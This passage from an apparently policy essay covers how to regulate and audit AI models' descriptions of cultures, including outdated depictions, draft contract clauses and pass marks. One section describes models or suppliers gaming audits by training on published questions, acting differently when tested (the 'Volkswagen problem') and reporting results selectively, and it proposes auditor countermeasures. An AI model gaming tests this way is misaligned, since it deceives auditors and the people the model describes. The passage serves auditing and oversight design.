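These proposals are all for developers, who could adopt them now without a law. None specifically concerns change over time. A developer could add a lot of Indonesian text, and the model could still give an outdated picture of Indonesia if most of that text was old.

Whether developers will act without a law depends largely on whether doing so is profitable. Radiya-Dixit and Bogen (2024) report in *Beyond English-Centric AI* that many leading models are trained on nearly a thousand times as much English text as text in other languages. They argue that companies put too little attention and money into working with the communities whose languages they claim to support.

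Opponents can reply that competition for customers in India and Indonesia will improve the models. It plausibly will fix errors that users notice, such as clumsy Hindi, but it is much less likely to fix outdated descriptions. A German who asks about Indonesian families usually can't tell that the answer is 20 years out of date, so they have no reason to switch to another model. The Indonesians the answer misrepresents may not be customers. This seems a better argument for regulation than the fear of erasure, because it doesn't depend on predictions about the future of culture.

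Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, proposes much more drastic rules. Sahoo argues that people notice when they lose their jobs or political influence, but may not notice when AI changes their culture, because culture shapes what they want in the first place. Boycotts and elections would then come too late. Sahoo therefore wants governments to track how far people, rather than AI systems, still control a country's culture, using the index

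$$C = w_p\pi_p + w_s\pi_s + w_r\pi_r + w_d\pi_d$$

The four scores measure how much of popular culture people create themselves ($\pi_p$), how much of the selection they do ($\pi_s$), how much they interact with each other rather than with AI ($\pi_r$), and how diverse AI-generated culture is compared with human work ($\pi_d$). The weights add up to 1. With equal weights, scores of 80, 50, 90 and 60 would give an index of 70.

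If any score fell too fast within a year, regulators would investigate, and the companies would have to prove their case. Citizens chosen by lot would set binding priorities and a minimum level of diversity. Companies would need permission before releasing new kinds of cultural AI.

Sahoo's argument is almost impossible to disprove. If people can't notice the loss, the absence of complaints doesn't count against the theory, and regulators would never know when they had done enough. The index would also miss outdated descriptions. A model that wrote a thousand very different stories about a country, all depicting its society as it was in 1990, could score well on diversity.

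### The fear of an official culture

Once a law requires models to represent a culture properly, somebody has to decide what that culture is. A government that wants to control public opinion would want to make that decision itself, and China's rules show that a state can make AI companies promote its values. Democracies have a milder version of the problem. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) warns that AI moderation meant to reduce conflict could also remove productive disagreement and push a culture towards conformity.

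An official description could also rest on a mistaken idea of culture. Natale, Biggio and Arora (2025), in *Global AI cultures*, stress that groups within a nation have their own cultures. They warn against treating AI as if it had no culture, but also against reducing other cultures to stereotypes. A ministry that listed the "authentic" customs of its people would be reducing their cultures to stereotypes.

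The best reply is to limit the duty to accurate description. A developer would have to ensure that the model's claims about what a population thinks or does match good evidence from a stated date. Nobody would decide which values are authentic, and the model wouldn't have to endorse them. A dissident could use the rule to challenge a model that exaggerated public support for the government.

This limit doesn't remove the danger entirely, because governments can also influence the evidence. Some ban surveys on sensitive subjects, and people may be afraid to answer honestly. The rule should accept evidence from independent and foreign researchers and, where reliable evidence is missing, let a model say that nobody knows what people think.

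### Majorities, minorities and human rights

Some Kenyans told the World Values Survey that a man can be justified in beating his wife. If a law required models to follow national values, a model might tell a Kenyan woman who asked for help that her husband was sometimes justified in hitting her. Critics are right to reject such a law, even if it is made democratically.

A duty of accurate description wouldn't have this effect. The model would have to report Kenyan opinion correctly if asked, including the share who think a man is never justified in beating his wife. Its advice to the woman would be a separate matter, which human rights and safety rules could govern.

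If the rule treats each country as one culture, it creates another problem for minorities. According to NUS, tests of cultural alignment often use nationality, ethnicity or language as a vague stand-in for culture. A model could match the national average and still misrepresent Kenya's Muslims or pastoralists. An accurate description must therefore include disagreement and, where the evidence allows, differences between large groups.

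Sahoo's answer is to guarantee minorities seats in the citizens' assemblies and let communities opt out of rules that conflict with their values. This would protect them better than a simple majority vote, but a community's representatives may in turn not speak for its own young people or dissenters. Allowing opt-outs from rules about accuracy would be a bad idea, because a community's leaders could then suppress true statements about the community.

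### Restrictions on speech

Developers who could face a fine for a wrong statement about a culture might make their models say less. A user who asks what Saudi men think about women's employment would then hear that it's wrong to generalize, even though good survey evidence exists. A model might also refuse to help a novelist write a prejudiced character, or a village that still lives by old customs.

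Blunt corrections can also make models less useful for fighting discrimination. In an example from Raman and colleagues, a developer changes a model so that it never produces racist language, and the model may then be unable to help people find clauses in old property deeds that barred certain races from owning or occupying a home. Raman and colleagues therefore oppose rules that fix what a general-purpose model must output in every context, and prefer duties to collect and share information about its effects.

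A cultural rule could follow this approach by requiring developers to test a large sample of answers, publish the results and address repeated errors, without penalizing them for individual answers. It could exempt fiction that readers know is fiction, but it should still cover lesson plans and travel guides, because their readers expect facts. It could also count unnecessary refusals as failures, as China's tests already do.

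A rule requiring developers to correct false descriptions of public opinion would still be a restriction, because the state would be influencing what the model tells people. But a company could comply without hiding any true statement or adopting any opinion, so the rule would be much easier to defend than a duty to promote certain values.

### The burden on small developers

Consulting communities properly is expensive. For its speech data set in 22 Indian languages, the research group AI4Bharat wrote conversation scenarios for particular states and even districts, then revised them after a pilot in a rural area. For example, it replaced "hailing a cab" with arranging transport for cattle or grain. The group found speakers through local partners and based their pay on daily wages in their districts. Radiya-Dixit and Bogen praise this work but acknowledge that such methods need considerable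 resources.

If every developer had to do the same for every country, only a few large companies, mostly American or Chinese, could afford it. The law would harm the local developers whom Kenya's strategy is meant to support. Sahoo's system of prior permission would make this worse, because a start-up can rarely wait for an assembly that meets in 18-month cycles.

Governments can reduce the cost by paying for tests that everyone may use, limiting the duty to models with many users, and letting a small company rely on its supplier's results for everything it hasn't changed. Radiya-Dixit and Bogen also describe a cheaper method, in which a model drafts test material and native speakers correct it. Checking descriptions against existing surveys costs less than collecting new data, so a narrow duty would also be the easiest for small developers to meet.

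Large technology companies have refused to comply with requests from African regulators, as Natale and colleagues point out, and a small country with few paying customers has little leverage over them. Binding duties may therefore work only if several countries adopt the same rule, or if a large market such as the EU requires companies to test how their models describe people elsewhere.

### Who should carry the duty

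The existing measures assign duties to very different people. The table shows who has each duty now, and who would be best placed to have it if the aim were accurate description.

| Duty | Who carries it now | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Promote local culture | Kenya's government | Governments, which can pay for data that no company would fund |
| Assess effects and consult | New Zealand's public agencies | The deployer or public buyer, who knows which communities a product affects |
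| Document and manage risk | Model suppliers and, later, those behind high-risk systems in the EU | The model developer, who knows the training data |
| Test | Singapore's government, and companies that made the New Delhi commitments | The developer for general tests, the deployer for the product's own tasks |
| Conform to official values | Companies that serve the public in China | Nobody |
| Stay neutral | Companies that sell language models to US federal agencies | The public buyer, through its contracts |

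Raman and colleagues propose a similar division between providers, who make a model available, and deployers, who build it into a product. Providers should study how their training decisions affect later uses and disclose who uses their models. Without this information, each side can blame the other when something goes wrong. Deployers should report what people use the product for and how it adapts to individual users. They should also collect information about the groups their users belong to, with strong privacy protection, because this information can endanger people such as non-citizens or gay users.

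A company that substantially changes a model before using it may also take on a provider's duties under the EU's Act. For example, a firm that fine-tunes a model on old Saudi newspapers should be responsible for the outdated picture of Saudi society that results, even if the original developer tested the model carefully.

Raman and colleagues also recommend testing both before and after release, with artificial and real data, by insiders and outsiders. A survey-based test before release could show that a model represents Saudi opinion as it used to be. Only a test of the finished careers service, using questions from real users, could show whether it discourages women from applying for jobs. A rule that covers only the model developer would therefore miss some of the most serious harm, while one that covers only the deployer would place the duty on someone who often can't correct the model.

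A public buyer can demand action from both without waiting for a new law. A ministry of education could ask bidders to show how their tutoring system describes several countries at different dates, test the system on the ministry's own lessons, and make the supplier correct any errors during the contract. Outsiders could check whether the ministry had done this, but only if they knew which systems it used. According to Adams and colleagues, fewer than one in five countries require their governments to disclose which systems they use.

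## Writing a rule that can be audited, and auditing against it

A ministry that writes only "the model shall be culturally aware" into its contract will struggle to enforce that clause. The supplier can say that its tutoring system supports forty languages, and the ministry can object that every Turkish family in the lessons lives in a village, but the clause doesn't specify which of these facts determines compliance. To make the clause testable, its author has to specify seven things in this order: the use covered, the populations, the reference data and their maximum age, the measures, the pass mark, the treatment of uncertainty, and the remedy. The pass mark comes fifth because a number such as 0.20 means nothing until the first four are specified.

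### From the use to the measures

A clause can cover everything a model does or only a single product. The broader clause suits a law aimed at developers, but an auditor can then run only a few tests on each use. A contract for a single product can list the tasks it covers, such as lessons, quizzes and answers to pupils' questions about life in other countries. It should also list what it excludes, such as stories presented as fiction.

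The populations in an audit should be chosen by whom the system describes, rather than by who buys it. A tutoring system sold in Poland describes Thais to Polish children, and hardly any Thais will see it. A fixed list of countries is easy to administer, but a supplier can correct the system's descriptions of those countries and neglect the rest. If the auditor draws the countries at random after the system is delivered, the supplier can't know which descriptions to correct. A buyer can combine the two methods by listing the few countries that matter most to its curriculum and drawing a larger group at random.

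The rule's maximum age for reference data has to take into account how old the existing surveys are. Of the 40 countries that Daryani and colleagues studied, at least 30 had their latest survey in 2020 or earlier. In December 2026, a five-year limit would exclude all of those, while a ten-year limit would exclude none of the 40. Whatever the limit, a country with old data should stay in the test, because otherwise the least surveyed societies would have the least protection. The auditor can commission a short poll there, or rely on local judges and report that no recent survey exists.

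No single measure covers all the errors, so the clause needs at least three: how close the model's estimates are to the latest survey, how well they follow the change between two surveys, and how often its ordinary texts present an outdated picture. The second measure should include countries where opinion hardly moved, so that a model can't score well by exaggerating change everywhere. For instance, increasing all of Claude's estimated changes by 56% would raise the share of the real change they capture in the ten directional countries from 45% to 70%, but the estimates for the four stable countries would then move by about 0.20, twice the real change.

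### What a pass mark decides

Daryani and colleagues' published scores show how much an audit's result depends on the pass mark. The table applies seven possible rules to the same four models. Distances are measured on the paper's equal-weight map.

| Rule | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance at most 0.20 | Pass (0.153) | Pass (0.177) | Pass (0.193) | Fail (0.238) |
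| The same, for the whole 95% interval | Pass (up to 0.182) | Fail (up to 0.208) | Fail (up to 0.224) | Fail (up to 0.278) |
| Median distance at most 0.20 | Pass (0.138) | Pass (0.156) | Pass (0.172) | Pass (0.200) |
| No country more than 0.40 out | Fail (Thailand, 0.462) | Fail (Japan, 0.466) | Fail (Thailand, 0.410) | Fail (Egypt, 0.479) |
| At least 0.70 of the change, ten directional countries | Fail (0.56) | Fail (0.45) | Fail (0.58) | Fail (0.68) |
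| At least 0.70 of the change, all 36 moving countries | Pass (0.82) | Fail (0.61) | Fail (0.67) | Pass (0.90) |
| Timing signal above zero in every version of the test | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Which model ranks first depends on which of these measures a regulator chooses. Qwen ranks last on distance but first on the size of change. Small differences in the pass mark matter just as much. All four models would fail if the maximum mean distance were 0.15, and all would pass if it were 0.25.

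The choice of countries can also change whether a model passes. Gemini and Qwen fail the 0.70 rule on the ten directional countries but pass it on all 36 countries that moved. The ten-country measurement is cleaner because reversals distort the ratio. But a developer could truthfully advertise the 36-country result unless the rule specifies which countries count.

An average can also hide a large error for one country. Gemini has the best mean distance of the four models but the worst result for Thailand. Its error there raises its mean over 40 countries by only 0.008. If its other results stayed the same, Gemini could place Thailand anywhere on the map and still keep its mean below 0.20. A rule based on the average therefore gives the supplier almost no reason to improve the description of Thais. A limit for each country would give the supplier a reason. A limit of 0.40 is lenient, since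 an error that large equals the average country's distance from the centre of the map.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

GPT's mean of 0.193 is below 0.20, but its 95% interval runs from 0.160 to 0.224. If 0.193 were its true average, an auditor who drew 40 similar countries afresh would still fail it about one time in three. The rule has to specify what happens in such cases, and there are three main options:

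- The model passes only if its whole interval is within the limit. This protects the people described, but only Gemini would pass.
- The model fails only if its whole interval is beyond the limit. This protects the developer, and only Qwen would fail. Even that verdict is fragile, because naming the survey year in the prompt moves the lower end of Qwen's interval from 0.202 to 0.199.
- If the interval includes the limit, the auditor collects more data before deciding.

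Collecting more data is usually the fairest option, provided that the rule limits the number of rounds. Under the 0.70 rule for directional countries, all four estimates are below the threshold, but only Claude's interval (0.28 to 0.62) is entirely below it. A regulator who had to prove a failure could therefore act only against Claude.

The auditor must also calculate an interval that reflects the right sources of uncertainty. Daryani and colleagues repeatedly resampled the countries on their list, so their intervals show how much the result depends on which countries are in the sample, but not how much it depends on the wording of the instructions. If a contract names its countries, the choice of countries adds no uncertainty, and the auditor needs an interval based on different wordings, repeated answers and the survey's own sampling error.

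*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* recommends leaving out questions on which a model's noise exceeds the differences between models. In its data, that would remove a median of four of the ten questions per model. This is sensible for researchers who want to know which culture a model resembles. It is risky in a rule, because a developer would benefit if its model answered sensitive questions erratically or refused to answer them. An auditor should report noisy questions separately and count unnecessary refusals as errors.

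### A duty to publish or a duty to reach a score

A required score gives buyers a standard to enforce and developers a reason to repair the model. But no published study has linked a particular distance on the map to harm. The gap between GPT's and Claude's mean distances could also easily be due to chance, so a regulator who fined GPT's developer but not Claude's might be punishing a difference that doesn't exist.

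Measurement error is less of a problem under a duty to test and publish, because readers can see the margin of error and judge the results for themselves. But a developer can publish a bad result in an appendix and do nothing about it, especially if the people its model misrepresents aren't its customers.

A general law should require developers to test and publish everything, and to correct large errors that a second test confirms. A public contract can require more, because the buyer knows how the model will be used and can choose another supplier.

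A rule could also require each new version to be no worse than the last. This avoids setting an arbitrary pass mark and is easier to measure, because both versions answer the same questions about the same countries. In Daryani and colleagues' data, the separate intervals for Gemini and GPT overlap, but a country-by-country comparison clearly shows that Gemini is closer to the surveys, by 0.040 (0.017 to 0.065). The drawback is that a poor model can meet the rule without improving.

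### A sample clause

This draft rule is for the ministry's tutoring system. It measures the gap on each question separately because opposite errors can cancel out in a map position, and it uses the 0-to-1 scale that Saha and colleagues used.

> 1. **Use.** This clause covers lessons, quizzes and answers that describe what people in a country think or how they live. It does not cover stories presented as fiction.
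> 2. **Populations.** The auditor shall test the five countries the curriculum covers most and fifteen others drawn at random after delivery. Where surveys allow, the auditor shall also test descriptions of large minorities and age groups.
> 3. **Reference data.** The auditor shall use representative surveys no more than ten years old and, to measure change, an earlier survey with the same questions. Where no suitable survey exists, the auditor shall say so and rely on the local panel.
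> 4. **Measures.** For each country, the auditor shall publish (a) the average gap between the system's estimates and the latest survey, (b) the direction and size of the change the system estimates, beside the change measured by the surveys, and (c) the share of texts in which a local panel finds an outdated picture of the country.
> 5. **Limits.** The supplier shall correct the system for any country where 4(a) exceeds 0.15 or 4(c) exceeds 10%. An unnecessary refusal counts as an error.
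> 6. **Uncertainty.** The auditor shall use at least three wordings, chosen in advance. A limit is exceeded only if the whole 95% interval lies above it. If the interval includes the limit, the auditor shall test once more with twice the sample and publish both results.
> 7. **Remedy.** The supplier shall correct the error within 60 days. The auditor shall then retest that country and five others. If the error remains, the ministry may withhold part of the fee or end the contract. A true statement supported by evidence never breaches this clause.

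The limits in paragraph 5 are placeholders, and the ministry should try them on several systems before signing a contract. Saha and colleagues counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 0.10 of the survey, so a limit of 0.15 leaves some room for error. The clause sets no limit for change, because tests of change are still too new and noisy to justify a penalty. Publishing the results would show whether suppliers improve, and a later contract could add a limit.

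The retest in paragraph 7 includes five other countries because a repair can shift errors from one group to another. A legislature could adapt most of the wording but would have to replace the curriculum with a list of common uses, and the withheld fee with a fine or an order to correct the errors.

### Carrying out the audit

The auditor first records the model's version, the date, the settings, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the supplier gives the model). It helps to run the tests twice, once on the finished product and once on the underlying model with neutral instructions. If the product describes Thais badly but the underlying model does not, the problem probably comes from the supplier's instructions or added data rather than from the model's developer.

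The auditor should also choose the wording of the test instructions before testing and report results for at least one alternative wording, as *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* recommends. In that paper's tests, which named no country, 25 of 29 rewordings changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer on how justifiable homosexuality is.

An auditor can find most errors of description with ordinary access, because the errors appear in the output. To find their cause, or to check whether the developer trained on the test questions, the auditor needs training records, internal test results and a log of changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns safety and security, proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would withstand deliberate deception. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for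 independent safety audits* (2026), the lowest level resembles the limited-access outside testing that AI companies already allow. A ministry could start at that level and reserve the right to see internal records if a serious error persists.

For the free-text part, the auditor must decide how many texts the panel will read. If the panel reads 60 texts about a country and finds no outdated picture, the true rate is probably below 5%, since the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of texts. Measuring a rate of about 10% to within three percentage points takes nearly 400 texts. An auditor can save money by having the panel read 60 texts for every country and more only where those contain errors. The texts should come from many different tasks, because an auditor learns little about lessons on work or school from 60 versions of the same wedding story.

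Local panels apply the coding sheet for free text, and they should also help choose the tasks. The model's rate of outdated pictures is hard to interpret on its own, so the auditor can mix in some texts by local writers without telling the panel which they are. If the panel finds an outdated picture in 8% of the human texts and 10% of the model's, the model may be no worse than a local author.

The auditor has to keep some questions hidden from the developer, which is difficult when survey results are public. The auditor can conceal which questions and countries are in the test, but the best hidden questions come from a new poll with unpublished results. Testing a hosted model also sends the questions to the supplier's servers. The contract should therefore forbid the supplier from keeping or training on them, and the auditor should retire some questions after each round.

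One audit a year isn't enough for a hosted model, because its provider can change it without telling anyone. A weekly test of perhaps 50 fixed questions would reveal large changes with little effort. The supplier should also give notice of any new model, system prompt or data source, and each should trigger a fuller test.

### Who chooses the questions

A developer that audits its own model can choose questions the model does well on, or fail to think of the ones that matter. *Teaching Parrots to See Red* (Shieh and Monroe-White, 2025) reviewed ten audits that AI companies had published about their own models: five from Anthropic, two each from Google and Meta, and one from OpenAI. The audits contained 23 evaluations of bias and discrimination, 14 of which used public tests.

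In 17 of the 23, the evaluators assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke bias, or started from openly harmful material such as hate speech. Most users do none of this. When researchers asked models for a story about a star student who helps a struggling one, one model made John the star and Maria, who had recently moved from Mexico, the struggling student. Across many stories, models gave struggling students names such as Juan disproportionately often, a pattern that evaluators would miss if they judged each answer on its own.

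The companies also relied heavily on other models as judges. Anthropic's tests used an OpenAI tool to label harmful text, OpenAI's used a Google tool, and Meta's used text that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated. An error in one company's tool could therefore pass unnoticed into another company's audit.

These audits date from about 2022 to 2024, so they don't show how companies test their models now. The review also doesn't prove that outsiders would have done better, because it didn't compare the companies' audits with independent ones of the same models. An independent firm that ran the same 23 evaluations would have missed the same problems. A rule should therefore require that the auditor have no stake in the result and that somebody other than the developer choose the questions, with advice from the people the model describes.

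### How a good score can mislead

A developer can train a model on an audit's published questions. If a model answers 80 of 100 published questions correctly but only 55 of 100 hidden ones of similar difficulty, the 25-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because its margin of error is about 13 points. The auditor should then rely on the hidden questions and investigate how the model was trained.

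A system might also behave differently when it is being tested. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A supplier could similarly give the auditor's account a better model or longer instructions. To guard against this, the auditor can buy ordinary accounts, spread the questions among them, and compare the answers with those from the official account.

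Selective reporting can mislead even when each reported result is accurate. In Daryani and colleagues' four versions of the timing test, Claude's signal was above zero in two and GPT's in one, so a developer who could choose which version to report could claim a timing signal for either model. The auditor should register the tests in advance and publish every one, including any that failed or that the auditor abandoned.

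Test questions also go out of date. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, studied this in hate speech detection tests, where the language changes quickly. In Britain, for example, "gammon" used to mean only ham but became a political insult. The researchers ranked 20 models on four fixed tests, then on two that accounted for changes over time. One used Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, and the other replaced words in 341 sentences with newly coined terms.

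With only 20 models, the study found no reliable link between a model's rank on the fixed tests and its rank on the others. The eight correlations ran from −0.31 to 0.19, and all their 90% intervals included zero. These results don't show that models that do well on the fixed tests do badly on the others.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also report that most models became worse at detecting hateful posts between 2017 and 2022. This is weaker evidence, because hateful posts seem to have become rarer in the sample. One small model never correctly identified a hateful post, and its score for harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. If it labelled everything harmless, the hateful share must have fallen from about half to under a third. That drop alone would lower the usual score for detecting hateful posts.

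The models were GPT-4o and older, and hate speech differs from a description of a society. But a cultural test can become outdated in the same way. Questions about whether women should work may help auditors distinguish good models from bad ones today but be of little use in ten years, when people disagree about something else. Replacing perhaps a fifth of the questions each year would keep the test current, while the rest would still allow comparisons over time.

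### What Illinois will audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes Illinois the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, every year starting in 2028. It covers companies with revenues above $500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

The audits won't cover how models represent societies, such as whether a model gives an outdated account of Thai family life. The auditor checks whether the company has published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and whether it has published the required reports about its models. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries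 out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

The Act comes closest to a rule on cultural awareness when it requires companies to list each model's supported languages and intended uses. An auditor could check that a company had listed Thai, but wouldn't have to check the model's output about Thai people. The list could still help a cultural auditor, because a company that names education as an intended use would have little reason to object to a test of the lessons its model produces.

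The Act's rules for auditors would transfer well to a cultural audit. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have the necessary expertise and may see all the material reasonably needed, including passages the company has redacted from public versions. The report must explain the methods, any serious departures from the rules and any conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, but may remove trade secrets and security information from the copy.

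One weakness is that the company chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope for another contract. For a cultural rule, a regulator could instead assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy on developers.

### Complaints and correction

People who see themselves misrepresented often have no way to demand a correction. In Illinois, the public can report critical safety incidents, but the Act defines these as events such as deaths, injuries and loss of control over a model. Only the state's attorney general can seek the main penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens cannot sue under the Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If a cultural rule copied this arrangement, a Thai person who saw a false description of Thai families in a Polish lesson would depend on an official in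 another country to pursue the matter.

A better rule would accept complaints from anyone in the population described, wherever they live and whether or not they use the product. It should also let organizations complain on their behalf, because a member of a persecuted minority may not want to give their name. A complaint should need only the text, the date and a reason to think the text is wrong.

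The supplier could have 30 days to answer a complaint. If the complainant disagrees with the answer, the auditor generates more texts on the same subject to see whether the error recurs. The supplier should correct the lesson if only one is wrong, but repair the system if the same mistake appears in 20 of 60 lessons. It should also tell teachers about serious errors, because improving the model doesn't correct worksheets they have already printed.

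Governments will complain as well. Suppose an embassy objects to a lesson's statement that support for army rule has grown in its country. If a sound survey supports the statement and the lesson gives the survey's date and the share of respondents who oppose army rule, the auditor should reject the complaint and publish the reasons.
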